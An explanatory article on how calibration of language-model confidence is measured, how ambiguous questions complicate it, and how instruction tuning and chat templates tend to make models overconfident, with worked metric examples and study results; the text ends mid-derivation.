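# Calibration and the handling of ambiguous questions in instruction-tuned language models

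## What are calibration and ambiguity in question answering?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, assign probabilities to pieces of text, and these can serve as a measure of confidence in an answer. When a calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, about 70% of them are correct.

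An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, with different answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 animated film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The person asking probably has one film in mind and may not notice that the question is ambiguous.

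A model answering a question like this can be uncertain about which film the asker means and about who voiced the snake in that film. Earlier research on the calibration of language models mostly used questions with one clear answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied both kinds of uncertainty together in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. They also looked at instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because it can change how reliable a model's confidence is.

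### From base model to instruction-tuned model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining uses a very large body of text to adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training is a base model. It treats a request as more text to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base version of the Ministral 3 model doing this with an instruction. Given only the Jungle Book question, a base model might well continue with a second film question, since trivia questions often come in lists. Experimenters avoid this with few-shot prompting, in which they put a handful of solved question-and-answer pairs before the question so that the likeliest continuation is an answer. In their tests on clear questions, Cole and colleagues put four such pairs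 before each question for PaLM, a base model from Google.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents one complete training recipe, describes SFT as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token loss as pretraining. The loss still depends on the probability the model assigns to each next token, but the tokens now come from helpful replies.

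Preference and reward training instead teaches a model to produce whole responses that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They collected people's rankings of outputs from a model that had been through SFT, and used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. They then trained the first model further by reinforcement learning, which made outputs that the reward model scored highly more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

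Two later methods have the same aim but don't use a learned reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The recipe in *OLMo-Detect* applies SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

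Papers apply the label "instruction-tuned" both to models that have had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to models that have had SFT and two further rounds of preference or reward training. A calibration result for one kind of model may not hold for the other.

### Calibration, ranking and selective answering

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who worked on image and document classifiers. Among all predictions with confidence p, a share p should be correct, whatever the value of p:

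P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, that means 80 right ones. No finite test can check this for every p, because confidence is a continuous quantity and most exact values turn up once or never. The usual way out is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

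ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and uses just four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
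| All | 100 | 62 | 0.62 | | ECE = 0.224 |

This model is overconfident at every level, by 22 points on average. Its confidence is still useful for ranking answers, because accuracy falls with confidence throughout the table, starting with the drop from the answers at 0.98 to those at 0.90. Double-checking the lowest-confidence answers first would therefore be a good way to find errors.

ROC-AUC measures the second quality, ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. In the example it is 0.79. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could squeeze all its confidences into the range from 0.95 to 0.99, in the same order, and keep the same ROC-AUC while becoming badly calibrated.

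Conversely, confidence scores can have an ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this happens when a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. For the 100 answers above, that confidence is 0.62.

The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a large early study from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as the chance level for a choice between two options.

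The last of the common metrics, C@80, measures how well confidence scores support selective answering, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough. Cole and colleagues use a confidence score s(q, a) for each question q and answer a, and a threshold τ. The system gives the answer with the highest score if that score is above τ, and otherwise abstains. Raising τ makes the system more accurate, but it answers fewer questions. C@80 is the largest share of questions, counted from the most confident down, that the system can answer with at least 80% accuracy. In the example, the top 30 answers are 90% right, the top 60 are 80% right (48 of 60) and the top 80 are 72.5% right, so C@80 is 60%.

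Here are the same 100 answers under three sets of confidences: the original ones, a corrected set that replaces each level with its true accuracy, and the constant.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | ROC-AUC | C@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.224 | 0.236 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.20 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 0.62 throughout | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 | 0% |

The original scores and the constant have the same Brier score to three decimal places, so the Brier score alone can't be used to tell them apart. The original scores rank well but are on the wrong scale, while the constant has the right average but provides no ranking.

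Which quality matters more depends on the use. An operator who has a few hundred marked answers can find the threshold that gives 80% accuracy, so good ranking is enough. Otherwise, the operator has to trust the confidences themselves. In the example, setting τ to 0.75 lets through 80 answers with a mean confidence of about 0.9, but fewer than three quarters of them are right.

ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the same answers can give somewhat different ECEs depending on how they are binned. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), while Kadavath and colleagues and Cole and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin also cancel out, so a small ECE does not rule out large errors on individual answers.

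### Uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the answer

Cole and colleagues explain the two uncertainties with an old-fashioned question-answering system, which translates a question into a formal query and then runs the query on a database. The translation can fail because the words fit several queries, and the lookup can fail because the database is missing information. They use "denotational uncertainty" for doubt about which meaning, or denotation, the question has, and "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt about its answer.

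The probability that a model gives answer a to question q then runs through the possible readings d:

P(a|q) = Σ P(a|d) × P(d|q), summed over all readings d

P(d|q) is the probability of a reading d given the question q, and P(a|d) is the probability of an answer a given that reading. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the 1967 film and 0.4 to the 2016 film. Suppose also that it gives the right name 90% of the time for the 1967 film and 50% of the time for the 2016 film, and that its wrong answers always name other people, never Johansson for the 1967 film or Holloway for the 2016 film.

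| Reading | P(d\|q) | Right name, given the reading | Right name, overall | Some other name, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 film | 0.6 | 0.9 (Holloway) | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 2016 film | 0.4 | 0.5 (Johansson) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Holloway gets a probability of 0.54, Johansson gets 0.20, and all other answers share the remaining 0.26. The top answer gets only slightly more than half of the probability, even though the model is confident about the older film.

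Uncertainty from an ambiguous question can be separated from uncertainty due to missing knowledge by removing one at a time. If the asker adds "in the 1967 film", the probability of Holloway rises from 0.54 to 0.9. If the asker instead adds "in the 2016 film", the top answer is Johansson at 0.5, so the model is no more confident than before, because the remaining uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. A model with perfect knowledge of both films would still split its answers to the original question 0.6 to 0.4, and training on more film credits would not change that split.

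Papers differ on how to classify ambiguity. Statisticians divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that no amount of training data removes, such as uncertainty about a fair coin toss or tomorrow's temperature. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance that more data could fix; their example is a model that gets the seventh decimal of the square root of 2 wrong. Many papers count ambiguity as aleatoric, since no training set can reveal which film a particular user has in mind. But the comparison with a coin toss is loose, because a model can ask the user which film they mean. Cole and colleagues treat ambiguity as separate from aleatoric uncertainty, which they say they do not address.

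Current language models do not translate a question into a formal query before they answer, so P(d|q) and P(a|d) cannot be read off directly. Their answers mix uncertainty about what the question means with uncertainty about the answer itself. A clear question about the 2016 film would yield a top answer with probability 0.5, and the ambiguous question yields one with probability 0.54, so the two cases look nearly the same from the output.

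Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of different correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. The Jungle Book question has two correct answers, but a model whose training data included only the newer film can produce just one, so the question is not ambiguous for that model. They also define a proper clarification as a rewritten question that spells out one reading and has a single answer, which must be a valid answer to the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent, so if the same actor had voiced the snake in both films, the question would not count as ambiguous despite having two readings.

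### Six ways to put a number on confidence

All the metrics above require a confidence score. There are several kinds, and most use sampling. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and the result is called its greedy answer. At higher temperatures, repeated runs can produce different answers.

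Suppose the greedy answer to the Jungle Book question is Sterling Holloway. Suppose also that of ten sampled answers, five are Holloway, two are Johansson, and the other three are wrong names that each appear once.

| Score | Value in the example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.30 (see below) | One answer and its token probabilities |
| Sampling repetition | 5/10 = 0.5 | The greedy answer and ten samples |
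| Sampling diversity | 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 | Ten samples |
| Entropy over meanings | 1.36 nats | Ten samples and a test for sameness of meaning |
| P(True) | Comes from a second query | The probability of the token "True" |
| Verbalised confidence | Comes from the model's own text | One response |

The most direct score is sequence likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. It measures the probability of one exact wording, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "Sterling Holloway", 0.15 to "It was Sterling Holloway" and 0.09 to "Sterling Holloway voiced Kaa". Together these make up the 0.54, but the likelihood of the greedy string is only 0.30. Length distorts the score further. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Some researchers correct for this by taking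 a per-token average, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, find little theoretical justification for doing so. Cole and colleagues add that the usual settings for generating text, such as temperature, change which answers the model produces in ways that the likelihood does not reflect.

Early results on calibration looked so good partly because they came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the model only had to pick one. Each answer was then a single token, so probability was not split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

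Sampling repetition is the share of sampled answers that match the greedy answer, here five out of ten. Cole and colleagues drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 and counted two answers as the same if they were identical after removing capitals and punctuation. The method needs no access to probabilities, so it works on a model that outputs only text, but it requires generating ten extra answers per question. The estimate is also coarse. If the true chance of Holloway is 0.54, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16, so 0.4 or 0.7 would not be unusual. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely tokens, which tends to push the share above the model's own probability.

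Sampling diversity is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. The example has five distinct answers, so its diversity score is 0.5. The repetition score is also 0.5, but only by coincidence. If five names appeared twice each, the diversity score would still be 0.5, but the repetition score would be 0.2. The diversity score can never reach 1, because there is always at least one distinct answer, and its maximum depends on the number of samples. Ten identical answers score 0.9, while three identical answers score only 0.67.

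Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is the proposal of Kuhn and colleagues. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, add up the probability in each group, and compute the entropy of the result:

−Σ p(group) × ln p(group)

Entropy is zero when all the probability is in one group, and it grows as the probability spreads across groups. Their example question asks for the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. To group answers, they use a smaller language model to predict whether two answers imply each other when read with the question. They checked it by hand on 300 outputs, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

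For the ten Jungle Book samples, using the counts as probabilities gives the five groups 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an entropy of 1.36 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, about 2.3. Entropy measures the spread of all the answers to a question, not the probability that Holloway is right. It can be used to rank questions, but because it does not run from 0 to 1, it must be converted to a probability before ECE can be calculated.

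All scores built on sampling measure how much a model's answers vary, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently. If training had led the model to give the same wrong name every time, repetition would be 1.0 and entropy zero. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary. When a question is ambiguous, the scores also count different correct answers as disagreement, as they do with Holloway and Johansson, who are each correct for a different film.

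P(True) is a score for a model's confidence in its own answer. In the version used by Kadavath and colleagues, the model first proposes an answer, and a second prompt then asks it whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Showing the model a batch of its own samples before it evaluated one of them improved the results. In the example, the second prompt would list the ten names and ask whether the answer "Sterling Holloway" is true. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, and that the scores are less well calibrated without solved examples in the prompt. Ambiguous questions add another difficulty because the second prompt does not specify which film the answer must be true of.

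Verbalised confidence is the simplest to obtain, because the model writes it down. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained a model to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with lines such as "Confidence: 59%". They also tried labels in place of percentages, and random first names ("john", "sam") did very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". The model evidently learned to use the labels as a code for its chances of success and relied little on their everyday meaning.

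Without such training, verbalised confidence tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues gave a set of mathematics problems to three recent open models and collected ten responses per problem from each. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and high values were common among the wrong answers too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on the small models it covers. It also reports that no number could be extracted from some replies.

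Using different prompts can complicate a comparison of confidence measures. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares verbalised confidence with token probability on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, using a separate prompt for each. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the questions, so a difference in confidence scores may partly reflect a difference in answers. The verbalised scores were still worse calibrated in the African languages even when the answers agreed, while in English the two methods were about equal.

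### Where ambiguous questions come from

Researchers studying this need ambiguous questions with their possible readings written out. Most of the work uses AmbigQA, which builds on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries answerable from Wikipedia. Raters judged whether each of 14,042 of these queries was ambiguous and, if it was, wrote a set of unambiguous versions, each with its own answer. Cole and colleagues quote the query "Where does the new fallout game take place?" One rewrite specifies the game *Fallout 76*, with the answer Appalachia.

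In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found 575 ambiguous questions in a random sample of 1,000 genuine user queries. These questions had 2,460 possible readings in total, or about 4.3 each. Su and Cardie also sorted the ambiguities by cause.

| Kind | Question | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Who was the president? | The year |
| Place | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | The United States or Britain |
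| Version | Who played Annie? | The version of 1982, 1999 or 2014 |
| Shared name | Who is Ben Stone? | Which of several characters |
| Scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Wording | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | A translation or a cultural symbol |

The Jungle Book question is ambiguous about the version. The categories overlap (the president example omits both the country and the year), and other researchers classify ambiguity differently. In their survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) found that two earlier papers had put the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, under unrelated headings. They propose three broad classes: syntactic (a sentence that parses in two ways, like "I saw the man with a telescope"),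 semantic (an unclear word or phrase) and contextual (missing background). Most of the kinds in the table are contextual, since the grammar and words are clear but the question lacks a detail such as a date or a place.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) covers only questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. Zhang and Choi estimated that these make up about 16.5% of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions. For the questions about time, annotators marked the period in which a known answer held, and crowd workers then supplied other periods with their answers. The questions about place are more artificial, because Zhang and Choi made most of them by deleting the location from a question that named one and having crowd workers supply alternatives.

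The difference in origin affects what each dataset can test. SituatedQA questions follow templates, and a model could learn to spot the missing date or place from the pattern alone, so Cole and colleagues used only AmbigQA to test whether a model can tell that a question is ambiguous. But AmbigQA's labels are human judgements. Some are mistaken, and even careful raters can disagree about what counts as ambiguous. "Where is the world cup going to be?" sounds clear to most people, who want to know the country, but fans in the host country may want the cities. Cole and colleagues conclude that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as the question, and that perhaps every query is slightly ambiguous.

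## How much calibration is lost when a model is instruction-tuned?

Most tests of how instruction tuning affects calibration use unambiguous multiple-choice questions and measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to the letter it chooses. The most common is MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects.

Kadavath and colleagues found that the calibration of their base models on such questions improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. In a quick side experiment, a version of their models after RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly over the options, largely fixed this on three tests.

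OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. The error rose about tenfold, but it started very low, and an average gap of about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still modest. The comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show which stage raised the error.

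### Open models before and after tuning

People also prompt chat models with a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. Researchers had tested tuned models only with the template and base models without it, so the template could have caused some of the apparent loss of calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template. They tested six open models from three families on MMLU, each in three forms: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. In each case they read the probabilities of the letters A to D immediately after the word "Answer:".

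| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Error rate, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

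On average, tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7. The template made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B, but for Llama 3.1 8B it hurt calibration nearly as much as tuning did. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, but the Brier score got worse at both steps, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

The last column helps to explain why the losses differ so much. A model that is fully confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B is close to this, with 58% accuracy and almost full confidence in every answer. Llama 3.1 70B, whose ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.109, makes half as many errors, and its ECE is about half its error rate. This ratio seems to depend more on a model's family than on its size. It is just over half for both Llama models, above 80% for the Qwen3 models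 and above 95% for the Gemma models.

This reading assumes that the table's ECE figures cover only the answer each model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but their figures don't match that description. If all four were scored, a model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy that put all its probability on one option would have an ECE of about 0.21, half the reported value, because its zero confidence in the other three options would mostly be right.

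Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found even larger losses in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which tests a remedy that merges base and tuned models. They compared base models with the official instruction-tuned releases on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
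| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points, so nearly all of the increase in ECE comes from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Hu and colleagues found that mean confidence rose from about 40% to over 90%.

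The tuned Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.48 on MMLU-Pro and 0.245 on MMLU. The gap arises because the model is almost fully confident on both tests but gets about half of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong and a quarter of the MMLU questions. The measured loss of calibration from tuning therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models themselves to isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, since official releases usually combine several stages of training. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Gemma2-2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one training dataset and to 0.185 with another. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either dataset, and Mistral-7B's from 0.041 to between 0.05 and 0.07.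 On a second, harder multilingual test, Mistral-7B's calibration improved slightly. In Yoruba, a language missing from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

SFT can thus damage calibration a lot or very little, depending on the model and the data. Preference training may do more damage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated.

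In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the tuned Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher ROC-AUC than their base versions, at every size and with all three confidence measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for two Qwen3 models, so the choice of model family can't explain the conflict. Differences in the questions, the prompts or the way of measuring confidence might. A loss still looks like the usual outcome, since all 11 models in the two tables above lost calibration. *SupportCal* (2026), a more recent paper on repairing calibration, similarly says that base models "often remain better calibrated" than their post-trained versions.

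### The ownership bias

The effect of the chat template led Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to suspect that tuned models are overconfident in an answer simply because it appears as their own. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that language models usually have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from text someone else supplied, but the markers in a chat template provide one.

To test the idea, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model an MMLU question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong, and the model had not produced any of them.

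They asked for confidence with P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", whose steps they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answers | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, "own" answer | ECE, tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
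| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Seven-step scale | 26.8 points | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the known tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result. The size of the bias varied widely. When models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, was between 8 and 22 points more confident in "its own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked.

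Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

To reduce this loss, an operator can take the model's answer, start a new conversation with a message that contains both the question and the answer as if the user had written them, and ask for the model's confidence in that answer. This needs no training and no access to the model's weights. In the averages above, it recovers about half of the calibration lost in tuning when confidence is measured by P(True), and over 80% when it is given as a percentage. On the seven-step scale, it leaves the tuned models better calibrated than the base models.

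The position of the answer may not account for all of these gains, because the wording of the prompts also changed, at least for percentages and the seven-step scale. The model had to rate "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

The scoring also favours lower confidence. Since only one option in four is correct, a model could reach an ECE of zero by always giving 25% as its confidence. With percentages and the seven-step scale, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as confidence did, which is what a general drop in confidence would produce.

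The Brier score is a stricter check, and always answering 25% scores 0.188 on this test. With the answers in the user's message, the tuned models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for the seven-step scale. Even with this fix, then, their best average was about the same as the constant guess, although the two Qwen3 models did far better on the seven-step scale, at around 0.06. The base models averaged 0.163 with P(True).

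The bias also appears outside the multiple-choice format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the models questions without options, each with a single answer to judge. Moving that answer to the user's message lowered average ECE by 6 to 18 points on an open-ended version of MMLU and by 8 to 14 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. But it made almost no difference on GSM8K for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B.

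### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

In the ownership test, percentages were the worst calibrated of the three measures. But three years earlier, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had found that the confidence chat models stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, often with half the ECE. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude.

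Tian and colleagues used open-ended questions from three sets: trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers, merging those with the same meaning and taking the share of the most common one. Their result therefore compares verbalised confidence with something close to sampling repetition, and is not direct evidence about token probabilities.

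The size of the gain depended on the questions and the prompt. GPT-4's ECE on the trivia questions was 0.078 from sampling and 0.024 from a stated probability. On the science questions, the same step only took it from 0.219 to 0.201. It fell to 0.056 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, so much of the improvement there came from making the model consider alternatives. (Tian and colleagues square the gaps when they calculate ECE, so their values are not comparable with those in the tables above.)

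Stated confidence did not always give better results. Claude 1 was worse calibrated on the science questions when it stated a probability for a single guess. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, stating a probability halved the ECE but made the scores less useful for selective answering.

The 2023 and 2026 studies measured different things, although their results look contradictory. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess for each question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in all four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and gives 80% confidence to any answer it sees would have an ECE of zero on its own best guesses. Over all four options, its ECE would be 0.55, since only 25% of them are correct.

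The 2023 method is closer to the situation of someone who receives a single answer and wants to know whether to trust it. The 2026 method tests whether a model can recognise a wrong answer, which matters more when the model has to judge several candidates. The 2026 study's comparison of base and tuned models is sound because both went through the same test, but its ECE values for verbalised confidence can't overturn the earlier finding.

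Despite that finding, verbalised confidence may be poorly calibrated in newer models too. The small models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* were badly overconfident even about answers they had chosen themselves.

### The newest models

No public figures show how much calibration the leading models of late 2026 lose in tuning. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after tuning remains an exception. Outsiders can't repeat it for closed models without the base versions.

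Factuality benchmarks come closest to filling the gap. In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall on more than 40 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

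Scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with a net score of 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time. For Claude Fable 5.1, on the older set of questions, the figure is nearly three quarters.

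Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer very readily, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

These scores reflect a choice between answering and declining, which is related to calibration but not the same. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model following this policy would still give some wrong answers.

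Two other projects do measure calibration in current models. Scale AI tests models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and publishes a calibration error for each model based on its stated confidence. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It found that calibration has noticeably improved in recent frontier models, but that agents have not become consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they will complete from those they will fail.

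## Why does post-training change calibration?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token and doesn't directly train its confidence in a whole answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple argue that base models' calibration is a by-product of this training, and that it can disappear when the training objective changes.

### Calibration as a by-product of next-token training

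They first treat a text generator as a classifier. The model answers a clear question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*?", many times at temperature 1, and the answers are grouped by meaning, as for semantic entropy. The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the model's confidence. This is close to sampling repetition, except that the answer is the most common meaning rather than the greedy string.

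Now suppose that on a large set of questions the model has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The training loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Counting only the choice between the top group and everything else, the average loss on these questions is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696 nats

If the model gave its top group 60% instead, the loss would be

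−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673 nats

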